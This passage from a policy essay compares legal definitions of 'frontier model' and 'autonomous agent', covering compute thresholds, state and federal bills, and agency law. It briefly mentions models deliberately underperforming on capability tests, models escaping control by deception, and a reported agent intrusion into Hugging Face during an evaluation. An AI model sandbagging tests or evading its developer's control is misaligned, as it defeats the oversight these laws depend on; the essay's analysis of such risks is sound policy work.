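All these comparisons assume that companies behave the same way before and after the law takes effect. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Britain's window tax, introduced in 1696, is an older example. The number of windows was a reasonable proxy for an owner's wealth until owners bricked up windows to pay less.

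We can test whether a definition is open to evasion by finding the easiest change that would take a product outside it and asking whether that change makes the product less harmful. For example, a factory that avoids a rule on toxic solvents by switching to water has reduced the harm the rule was meant to prevent. A compute threshold fails the test if a developer can stop just below it and recover the same dangerous ability in some other way.

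Suppose the developers of 3 of the 8 dangerous models that A catches do this. A then misses 5 models, and its total rises to 5m + 20, which is lower than B's only if m is below about 21, instead of 85. But developers could also evade B, for instance by training a model to do badly on the tests while keeping the abilities they measure, so a fair comparison has to estimate evasion under both definitions. Since most evasion starts only after a rule exists, regulators could pay a team to look for loopholes beforehand, much as companies hire people to break into their own networks.

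Weitzel argues that vague definitions can attract risk-taking developers, who can exploit the uncertainty, while complicated ones give developers more ways around the rules. His example is a rule on abusive images that defines AI as generative adversarial networks, a common method of making images in 2018. The rule would miss diffusion models, the most common method by 2024. Developers had good technical reasons to switch, so this isn't clearly a case of gaming the definition. A definition can lose accuracy over time even if nobody is trying to avoid it.

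### Whether the comparison is circular

One could object that this method is circular, because scoring a definition of dangerous models requires knowing which models are dangerous, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need the definition. The weights are also a problem, because each side can choose a value for the weight m that makes its own definition score highest.

The objection about knowledge is weaker than it looks. Experts might spend months studying each of 100 models, but doing this for every later model would be far too slow and expensive, so they need a definition for those. People who disagree about a general definition may also agree about particular cases. Someone who wants to regulate spreadsheets and someone who doesn't can both accept that a formula for adding up travel expenses should not be regulated. They can test their definitions against such cases, and sometimes revise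 a judgment about a case when it conflicts with a well-supported definition. The philosopher John Rawls called the result of this mutual adjustment "reflective equilibrium". The process is circular in a sense, but both the definitions and the judgments about cases remain open to question.

The objection about weights is partly right, because no calculation can show how bad it is to miss a dangerous model. But a regulator who states no weights still relies on some. If she chooses A over B in the original example, she is acting as if a miss is no worse than 85 wrong inclusions. If she publishes that figure instead of saying only that A is "more practical", critics have much more to dispute. They can bring evidence about the harm a missed model would do, or argue that she has undervalued the people who would suffer it.

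Unstated weights also make it harder to judge comparisons in the research literature. Chen uses Carnap's criteria to assess six definitions of intelligence and concludes that a seventh, his own, is best. It combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from those predictions. He may be right, but he doesn't state his weights, so a reader who values simplicity more than he does can't tell how much more weight simplicity would need to change the result.

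Using numbers can make a guess look like a measurement, and a single total hides who bears the burden. The 20 harmless models that A covers might all belong to universities, which some people would consider unfair even if the total were low. Publishing the separate counts and the value of m at which the ranking changes gives readers more information. Two legislators who put m at 200 and 5,000 disagree enormously about the danger, but both should vote for B if they accept the other figures and A and B are the only options.

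## Defining "frontier model"

In everyday use, "frontier model" is a relative term. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, applies it to the most advanced models at a given time and lists seven in May 2026, each from a different company. An older model can drop off such a list when a company releases a better one. American laws apply the term to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. Models above that threshold stay above it, so the legal category keeps growing while the everyday one remains small.

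### From a research paper to state laws

The term entered policy debate largely through *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. This definition makes the purpose of the category clear, but a company can't use it to tell whether a model it hasn't built yet could be that dangerous. They therefore suggested that regulators might count any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, as a frontier model.

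Executive Order 14110 used both approaches a few months later. Its main definition was of a "dual-use foundation model", which had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, be useful in many contexts, and perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security. The order's examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform that well, and it still qualified if it had safeguards against misuse.

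The order set an interim threshold for reporting duties of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less. The 10^26 threshold was therefore above the compute used for any model that developers or officials had experience with.

The version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 also covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with any models likely to perform as well as those. The final version dropped the performance test and added a condition that training must cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which imposes lighter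 duties but uses the 10^26 threshold again.

Maldonado traces the definition across three states in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act at first included a cost condition and also covered distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language, which Illinois has also used.

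| Text | Status | Compute | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, stopgap | Revoked | Above 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | None |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Replaced by the final version | Above 10^26 | *Or* similar expected performance |
| SB 1047, final | Vetoed | Above 10^26 | *And* a cost above $100 million |
| California SB 53 | In force | Above 10^26 | Revenue of $500 million for the strictest duties |
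| New York RAISE Act, original | Amended | Above 10^26 | *And* a cost above $100 million; distilled models also covered |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | In effect from January 2027 | Above 10^26 | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Above 10^26 | As in California |

Utah legislators considered the same pairing of 10^26 operations and $500 million in HB 286, which died in the state senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). As with the OECD's definition of "AI system", the agreement among states is better explained by copying than by experts independently finding the right line. Copying also helps developers, who can do one calculation for several states.

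### Counting training compute

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. The model does roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, to predict the token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has a version with 405 billion parameters, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

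6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's training compute was nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, but less than half of California's threshold. To exceed California's, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

Many models save compute by using only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula should count only the parameters in use, because the others do no arithmetic. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for any one token, and learns from 20 trillion tokens. The formula then gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. An outsider who knew only the model's total size would count all the parameters and get 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both.

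Developers and officials also have to agree on which computation counts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that published estimates usually include only the final run of the main training stage, leaving out test runs and later fine-tuning. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of initial training and 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model in California, although the usual estimate would put it below the threshold.

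### Other things a definition could measure

Compute has advantages besides being easy to estimate and check. Nobody can train a large model without it, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies because they can't afford very large training runs. The number of parameters and the amount of training text are also measurable, and *Legal Considerations* describes them as useful backups. But compute is more closely related to performance than either and harder to manipulate.

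A threshold based on the cost of training targets wealthy developers more directly, but prices change for reasons unrelated to danger. A model doesn't become safer when chips get cheaper, and more people can then afford to train one like it. The final version of SB 1047 used average market prices for cloud computing, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so companies would have estimated the cost that decided whether the bill covered them.

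Capability is closer than training compute to what worries legislators. A definition based on what models can do still works when developers learn to train them with less compute. However, developers can't measure capability until the model exists, and good tests for very general models are hard to write. Drafters also have to decide whether to count abilities that a model lacks but could easily acquire. The executive order counted them, which made sense for a safety rule but obliged companies to guess what other people might do to their models.

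In theory, a definition based on risk could be the most accurate, because it could exclude a highly capable model that is demonstrably safe. But risk is even harder to measure than capability. And if safeguards lower a model's risk enough to take it out of the category, the rule requiring them stops applying, and the developer may remove them, making the model risky again. The executive order avoided this problem by ignoring safeguards when it classified models.

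*Legal Considerations* also discusses an "epistemic" element, which would cover models that regulators don't yet understand. US law treats chemicals this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the country, and any chemical missing from it counts as new and needs the agency's clearance before manufacture. A list of familiar AI models would keep the category close to the everyday sense of "frontier", because models would leave the category as officials came to understand them. But a model could then leave just as officials learned it was dangerous, unless another rule covered it. Officials would also need a way to recognise unfamiliar abilities before seeing them, which in practice probably means another proxy.

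The number of users matters for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, and the EU counts it among the factors for judging systemic risk. It is much less informative about catastrophic misuse, because one group of attackers could do great damage with a model that has few other users, and a model used only within a company has no customers.

Legislators can also define the developer instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating large AI developers as entities, as American law often does with companies in finance and insurance. They point out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so the properties of a single model explain less and less of what a system can do. A rule based on the developer also keeps applying when the developer changes its methods. Arnold and Bernardo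 (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments written at the Institute for Law & AI, instead prefer a definition based on compute combined with other measures, because they think the special problems come from the models, whose makers vary considerably.

Revenue is the usual measure of a developer's size, and companies already calculate it for their accounts. But it shows how much a company sells rather than what it is building. A laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a very powerful model before it has any customers.

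### What "and" and "or" do

Adding a condition to a definition with "or" can only widen it. The May version of SB 1047 added a performance test this way, which protected against under-inclusion as training became more efficient. The final version had a cost test joined with "and". Because a condition joined this way can only narrow a definition, the test protected against over-inclusion as computing became cheaper.

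The cost test made no difference at first, because 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. If a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it does 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. At a rent of $2 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million. If the rent fell to $1 an hour, the same training run would cost about $69 million, and the model would no longer meet the definition.

When a definition uses both "and" and "or", its meaning depends on how the conditions are grouped. For example, a law might cover developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and that either earn or spend a large amount. If the grouping is unclear, someone could read the clause as covering every company that spends a large amount, including a supermarket chain.

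### Distillation, fine-tuning and long answers

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, which gives the small model many of the larger one's abilities with much less compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and distils it into a smaller one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Unless officials also count the larger model's training, the smaller model falls far below the 10^26 threshold, even if it gives nearly the same help with a cyberattack. The original RAISE Act explicitly covered distillation, but New York dropped that provision when it adopted California's wording.

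Whether it should have done so depends on the duty. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that duties which mainly produce paperwork need to apply only once to a group of similar models, while rules meant to prevent particular uses may have to cover distilled models too. A company shouldn't have to publish ten nearly identical safety plans, but if one of the ten models leaks, a thief can misuse it whether or not the company wrote a plan for it.

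Fine-tuning can make the definition too broad. SB 53 adds the compute used in later training to that of the original run, so a hobbyist who slightly adjusts a freely available model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP has arguably developed a frontier model. The hobbyist would still avoid the strictest duties, which apply only to developers above a revenue threshold. SB 1047 dealt with the problem more directly by treating a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

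None of these counts includes the compute that a model uses to answer questions. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 405 billion parameters needs roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. If it first generates 100,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, it needs about a hundred times as much, and it may solve problems that it would otherwise get wrong. A developer can therefore improve performance without adding training compute. Arnold and Bernardo reply that with the same amount of compute for answering, a model with more training compute still tends to do better. This supports using training compute to rank models, but it doesn't justify a fixed threshold, because a model below the threshold can match one above it by using more compute to answer.

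### Whom the federal bills would cover

Several bills before Congress in 2026 differed in coverage mainly by the size of the developer. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). They changed this test in the July bill that followed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

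The July bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and, like SB 53, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" must also have had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the previous 36 months. These developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also face assessments by licensed outside organisations. According to a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, tying coverage to research spending spares smaller innovators needless red tape.

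Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a framework in June and later gave members of Congress a draft bill based on it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework covers a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act also has two financial tests, but a developer must meet both to be covered.

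The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Act would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

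A hypothetical case of three developers shows how much the choice of test matters. Each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million, and earns all its revenue from that model. The amounts are the same every year.

| Invented developer | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | SB 53, strictest duties | FRONTIER Act, "large" | Anthropic's framework | AI Kill Switch Act |
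|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New laboratory with few customers | $10 million | $1.5 billion | No | No | Yes | No |
| Growing laboratory | $100 million | $500 million | No | Yes | No | No |
| Established seller | $600 million | $200 million | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The new laboratory is the most worrying omission. It spends more on AI than the other two together, but the FRONTIER Act's main duties don't apply to it because it sells almost nothing. The $50 million revenue condition may be meant to protect start-ups, but a company that spends $1.5 billion a year can afford to write a safety plan. Removing the condition would cover the laboratory without affecting any company that spends less than $1 billion in three years. Anthropic's wording, which uses "or", already covers the laboratory. It also covers well-funded newcomers that might compete with Anthropic, though this doesn't make the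 wording worse.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act tells a new official in the Commerce Department to set the thresholds so that they include models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't, but it only allows the official to raise the thresholds. If developers learned to build dangerous models with 10^25 FLOP, the official couldn't lower the thresholds to cover them. In November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

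By December, two stronger proposals had followed it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares what the three would require. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. A draft of the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, or the inputs that developers put into frontier models.

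These duties limit which definitions can work. A licence for release can depend on capability tests, because the model exists by the time the developer applies. A limit on inputs has to take effect before or during training, when nobody can test the finished model, so the definition has to be based on something like compute. A duty to test before internal use works only if the definition includes models without customers or revenue. A mistake about which models are covered also does more harm when the government can stop a release than when it can only demand a published plan.

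Anthropic's draft bill uses a risk test for the stronger power to block a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could use this power only if a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Applying the risk test at this late stage avoids some of its problems, because officials would have test results and only a few models to examine. But a court would still have to decide how likely a harm must be before it counts as foreseeable and imminent.

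### An attack by an unreleased model

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. The incident is a fair test of the definition because it resembles the harm that a shutdown power is meant to stop.

The bill, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, would probably not have applied to the breach. It covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. An unreleased model also earns nothing from customers, so it would fail the revenue condition. Even if the system were covered, an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began inside a test.

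The revenue condition creates a gap even for models on sale. If the $500 million must come from the same system in the previous year, a model released in January has no revenue that qualifies. It could stay outside the law during the months when people know least about it. The bill might avoid this by treating each new model as a version of one continuing system, but coverage would then depend heavily on how "system" is defined.

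An exclusion for testing is reasonable because testers try to make models behave badly, and if they had to report every success to the government, they might test less. The exclusion is a problem only when the effects spread beyond the test, so a better clause would exclude incidents whose effects stay within systems that the tester owns or has permission to attack. The limit to third parties is harder to defend. It would make sense in a consumer protection law, but a model can harm people outside a company even if they can't buy it.

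The FRONTIER Act deals with this case better. Its definition of a foundation model includes models "made available or used" in commerce, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's own development and use of a model. Developers would have to decide whether a model is safe enough to use internally. Loss of control over a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident, with no exception for tests. A model like the one in the breach would therefore have a good chance of being covered if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, although a developer might argue that internal testing is not use in commerce.

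### The dispute over compute thresholds

Maldonado thinks the 10^26 threshold has no strong technical basis. No model on the market had crossed it when the executive order adopted it, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado concludes that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, and that it will also miss capable models trained more efficiently. She wants Congress to direct a federal centre for AI standards to develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

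Arnold and Bernardo answer the general charge that thresholds are arbitrary by comparing them to speed limits. Nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles an hour, but a law has to put the limit somewhere. This is a good defence of choosing one number from a range of reasonable ones, but it doesn't show that the law measures the right thing. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the AI developer Cohere, makes this point by contrasting compute with thresholds such as low birth weight, which doctors use because they have clear evidence that it predicts harm.

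Cohere argues that data quality, later training and better architectures also affect what a model can do, and that capability is only one influence on risk. As evidence, it points out that Falcon 180B does worse than the far smaller Llama 3 8B. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters, but the difference in training compute is much smaller, because its developer trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama about 7 × 10^23, a ratio of roughly five. The example still shows that a later model can do more with less compute, but it gives little reason to expect that a small model trained with little compute will outperform the best models of its own time.

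The defenders mostly accept that compute is an imperfect measure of danger, but argue that it makes a good first filter because developers and officials can apply it early and with little dispute. Arnold and Bernardo add that differences in compute are often as large as a factor of ten, so most developers will know which side of the threshold they are on. They also agree with the critics that capability is a better guide to risk, and recommend using both measures together. The remaining disagreement is about whether compute alone should decide coverage, and how quickly anyone could produce capability tests that are good enough to help.

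Both sides sometimes overlook a remaining disagreement about what the category is for. If it exists to catch models that nobody understands yet, 200 models above the threshold is a clear failure, and legislators should raise the threshold as developers train larger models. If it exists to catch dangerous models, that count alone doesn't show that the threshold has failed. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon in 2025 can still do so in 2030, and if developers need less compute to reach that ability, legislators should lower the threshold. Maldonado wants the category to track both the current frontier and the greatest future risks, but those aims can require moving the threshold in opposite directions.

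The original figure was justified for the first of these purposes because it lay just beyond the largest models of its time. That justification no longer held once developers began to exceed the figure routinely. Defending 10^26 today requires a different argument, such as evidence that models above it are much more likely to be dangerous, or that covering harmless models imposes little burden.

### Scoring two definitions

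Suppose one definition covers every foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as California's does, and another covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP that also score high on a published test of dangerous abilities.

| Test | Compute alone | Compute and capability |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | Those below 10^26, including many distilled models | Those below 10^25, and those whose abilities the test fails to detect |
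| Harmless models covered | All those above the line | Few, if the test is accurate |
| When the developer knows | Before training | After training |
| Agreement between officials | High, except close to the line | Depends on how exactly the test is specified |
| Easiest evasion | Stop just below the line and rely on longer answers | Train the model to do badly on the test |
| Cost of applying it | Very low | A test for every model above 10^25 |

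Sexton reports that Epoch AI projects 239 models above 10^26 FLOP and 357 above 10^25 for 2030. The other figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose that 10 of the 239 largest models are dangerous, as is 1 of the 118 between the two thresholds. Suppose also that the test detects 9 of the 10 larger dangerous models and the 1 smaller one, and clears 95% of the harmless models.

Each definition then misses one dangerous model, so the comparison depends only on how many models each wrongly covers and how many tests it requires. The definition based on compute alone wrongly covers 229 models. The paired definition wrongly covers about 17 but requires 357 tests. If wrongly covering one model is as bad as running c tests, the totals are 229c for compute alone and 17c + 357 for the paired definition. The paired definition has the lower total when c is above about 1.7.

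A duty to publish a safety plan might well cost a developer less than a thorough test of dangerous abilities, which can take specialists weeks. If so, compute alone would be the better definition for a law like SB 53. A licence that could delay a release by months would cost far more than a test, so a definition that pairs compute with testing would suit the MONITOR Act better. Defenders of compute thresholds could therefore be right about publication duties, and critics could be right about licensing.

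The result depends on how many dangerous models fall between the two lines. If there were none, compute alone would miss no dangerous models and the paired definition would miss one, so the comparison would have to include the harm from that miss. If there were five and the test found them all, compute alone would miss five and the paired definition would miss one. Evidence about models in this range would therefore help more in choosing between the definitions than further argument about whether 10^26 is arbitrary.

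A duty that applies during training has to depend on compute, whatever the value of c, so timing can override the calculation. Arnold and Bernardo recommend that laws use several definitions where their duties differ. A statute could require security for every training run above a certain size, but require a licence only for models that do well on the test.

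## Defining "autonomous agent"

The word "agent" had a legal meaning long before computer scientists borrowed it. In law, an agent acts for someone else, the principal, and can change the principal's legal position. A letting agent with authority to sign leases binds the landlord by signing one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) quotes an Australian judgment that describes agency as an authority or capacity "to create legal relations" between a principal and third parties. In computing, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A program that plays chess against itself is an agent in this sense, though it has no principal.

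### When a text slides between the two meanings

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who tells a shopping agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and finds that it has booked a much more expensive room than she expected. The rule that agents bind their principals does not by itself show that she has to pay, because that rule applies to agents in the legal sense and the software is called an agent in the computing sense.

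Whether a legal agent binds its principal depends on the agent's authority, which Baker McKenzie, another law firm, divides into actual and apparent. Actual authority is what the principal expressly or impliedly allowed. Apparent authority exists when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. A court that applied these rules to the hotel booking would ask what limits the user set and what the hotel had reason to believe. The software's skill at planning trips would be of little help in answering either question.

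The E-SIGN Act, a US statute of 2000, mostly rules out the opposite argument, that nobody has to honour the booking because software isn't a legal person and so can't be an agent. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without a person reviewing it at the time. A contract isn't invalid solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the law attributes the agent's action to the person it would bind. Courts are far from settling when to attribute an action in this way. Blycha and colleagues report that Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it was unclear when an AI agent's actions would bind the user.

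The word "autonomous" causes a related problem, because a company might argue that it isn't liable for what its software did "on its own", just as an employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of the job. According to Baker McKenzie, California bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

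It may also be unclear who the principal is. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a developer that instructs a shopping agent to favour retailers who share their revenue, without the user seeing the instruction. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law has no category for them.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which he published as a draft in June 2026 and introduced in July, uses both meanings of "agent". The bill would require large online platforms to let people use software agents to shop, post and manage their accounts. The press release, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), defines an AI agent in the computing sense, as a system that perceives, decides and acts in pursuit of a goal. A summary from the Office of Senator Mark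 Warner (2026) says agents will act with a "duty of loyalty" to their users, an idea from the law on human agents.

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) places its duties on the software. For example, an agent must act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person" and must not benefit itself at the user's expense. Because software can't pay a fine, the draft also requires the provider to take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents comply, and attributes a "pattern or practice" of violations to the provider. If an agent makes one ruinous purchase despite reasonable precautions, it isn't clear that anyone owes a penalty. The draft could have avoided this doubt by placing the duties directly on the provider.

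### Comparing the wordings

In January 2026, Singapore's government published a governance framework for agentic AI, which it defines as systems that can plan across several steps to reach specified objectives, "using AI agents" (quoted in Raji and Bashir, 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*). The framework states that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but lists features that agents usually have, such as some independent planning and action over multiple steps towards a goal set by the user.

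The AI AGENT Act regulates a "custodial user agent", a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on her behalf, in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. *Mind The Gap* compares eleven official and industry frameworks and proposes its own definition, drawn from the documentation of six AI developers. Baker McKenzie quotes a shorter description from the OECD.

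| Element | Singapore's framework | AI AGENT Act, June draft | *Mind The Gap* | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Set by the user | None, but the agent acts on the user's behalf | Defined goals | Specific goals |
| Planning | Some independent planning | Not required | Required | Not mentioned |
| Tools | Given as examples, such as web search | Not required, but the agent deals with a large platform | Tools, external systems and other agents | Used "as needed" |
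| Number of steps | Multiple | Not mentioned | Multiple | Not mentioned |
| Human involvement | "Some degree" of independence | The user authorises the agent and can revoke this | Minimal once someone has set the objectives | "A degree of autonomy" |

Singapore openly acknowledges the lack of consensus, and its wording works well enough as advice. The wording would be a poor basis for a penalty, because "usually" leaves companies unsure whether a system with only some of the features counts. The definition of agentic AI also relies on the term "AI agents", so it is only as clear as the list of features.

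The AI AGENT Act's definition includes almost none of the technical criteria a computer scientist would look for, and it doesn't require artificial intelligence, which the draft defines separately. A short script that reposts a user's photographs could qualify if the user had properly authorised it. The Regulatory Review describes the bill as covering programs that use an AI model to plan, act and use tools, but the June draft's definition includes none of these conditions.

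This breadth suits the bill's main purpose, which is to stop platforms from shutting out software that competes with their own. A simple price-comparison script needs access as much as a sophisticated agent does. The breadth suits the bill's registration duty less well. The draft counts a user who runs an agent for herself as a provider, so she would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before her own script could use a platform's interface for agents.

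The definition in *Mind The Gap* is the most specific of the four, but its last clause would be a mistake in a safety law. It says that an agentic system adapts to human feedback while "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". A system that ignores its instructions and guardrails doesn't fit that description, so a law that copied the definition would arguably stop applying when the system became dangerous. It would be better to make developers responsible for keeping their systems within those limits.

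Other official definitions exclude some agents or misdescribe how most of them work. *Mind The Gap* reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents. A report for the European Commission similarly defines it as a multi-agent system. Both definitions exclude a single agent, even one that can rewrite a company's database. Guidance from New South Wales says that agents adapt continuously through learning, but most deployed agents run on a model whose parameters no longer change. Their apparent memory is usually stored text that the software feeds back to the model. Still, an agent that reads this text can behave differently next week, and a regulator may care more about that change in behaviour than about where the text is stored.

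The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did not define agents separately in its 2023 framework for managing AI risks, which treats them as AI systems with varying levels of autonomy. In January 2026 it asked for public comments on securing "AI agent systems", which it described as able to plan and take autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. No legal duty depends on that description. The AI AGENT Act would have NIST find or write standards for verifying an agent's identity, so NIST might influence which software counts as an agent in practice.

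### Whether agents need a category of their own

The EU AI Act doesn't define "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, consider this a deliberate choice and argue that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. They describe five features that set agents apart from other AI systems:

- They break a goal into smaller tasks and choose the order.
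- They use outside tools, such as databases and web browsers.
- They carry out intermediate steps without asking for approval each time.
- They change things outside themselves, for instance by sending emails or making payments.
- They check the results and adjust the plan.

According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent's duties under the Act depend on the field it works in, the external actions it takes, and whose rights those actions affect, not on any of these features. Among the nine kinds of agent they compare, a recruitment agent ranks candidates, writes to them and books interviews, and a sales agent does the same with potential customers, booking meetings instead of interviews. The software could be nearly identical, but the recruitment agent is high-risk under the Act, while the sales agent mainly has to meet transparency and data protection rules.

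*Mind The Gap* argues that existing definitions miss what makes agents risky. A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to software that repeatedly carries out its text as a command, gives it the result and asks for the next command. The risk depends on what the software lets the model do. An old, small model with permission to change a live database can do more damage than the most advanced model with no tools. A definition based on how advanced the model is, such as a compute threshold, would cover the advanced model but miss the small one.

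That argument is convincing against using "frontier model" as a substitute for "agent", but weaker against the AI Act, which regulates systems as well as models. *Mind The Gap* says that the Act's division between providers and deployers fails when a company takes someone else's model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a customer database. But Nannini and colleagues point out that the provider of a model and the provider of a system built on it can be different companies with different duties. The company in this example has built a system, so it would normally be that system's provider.

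Nannini and colleagues are right that agents are already covered, but that doesn't guarantee that the duties suit them. Their entry for coding agents includes the Act's transparency rules, a separate cybersecurity law that applies when the code goes into products, and a draft cybersecurity standard that lists open-ended code execution as a risk. But the standard supports a requirement that applies only to high-risk systems, and a coding agent that manages an ordinary company's servers could delete all of them without being classed as high-risk. They also acknowledge that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specific to agents by early 2026, and conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

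Although they reach different conclusions, both sides want regulators to consider what a system can do to the outside world. A legislator could base a duty on those capabilities without using the word "agent". For example, a rule on logging and access limits could apply to any AI system that can spend money, run code or change other people's records without a person approving the action. This rule would cover the coding agent, but also a spam filter that deletes messages, which probably needs an exemption. A separate legal category becomes useful if several duties should apply to the same systems, because legislators can then state the conditions once.

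### Autonomy as a matter of degree

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels of autonomy for deciding who is liable when an agent causes harm. It borrows the idea from British law on self-driving cars, under which the person in the driving seat isn't liable for how the car drives itself. At Levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and liability stays mostly with the user. Liability starts to move towards developers at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human intervention, so developers bear more of the liability. The brief isn't entirely consistent about Level 3, which it elsewhere groups with the levels at which the user is in charge.

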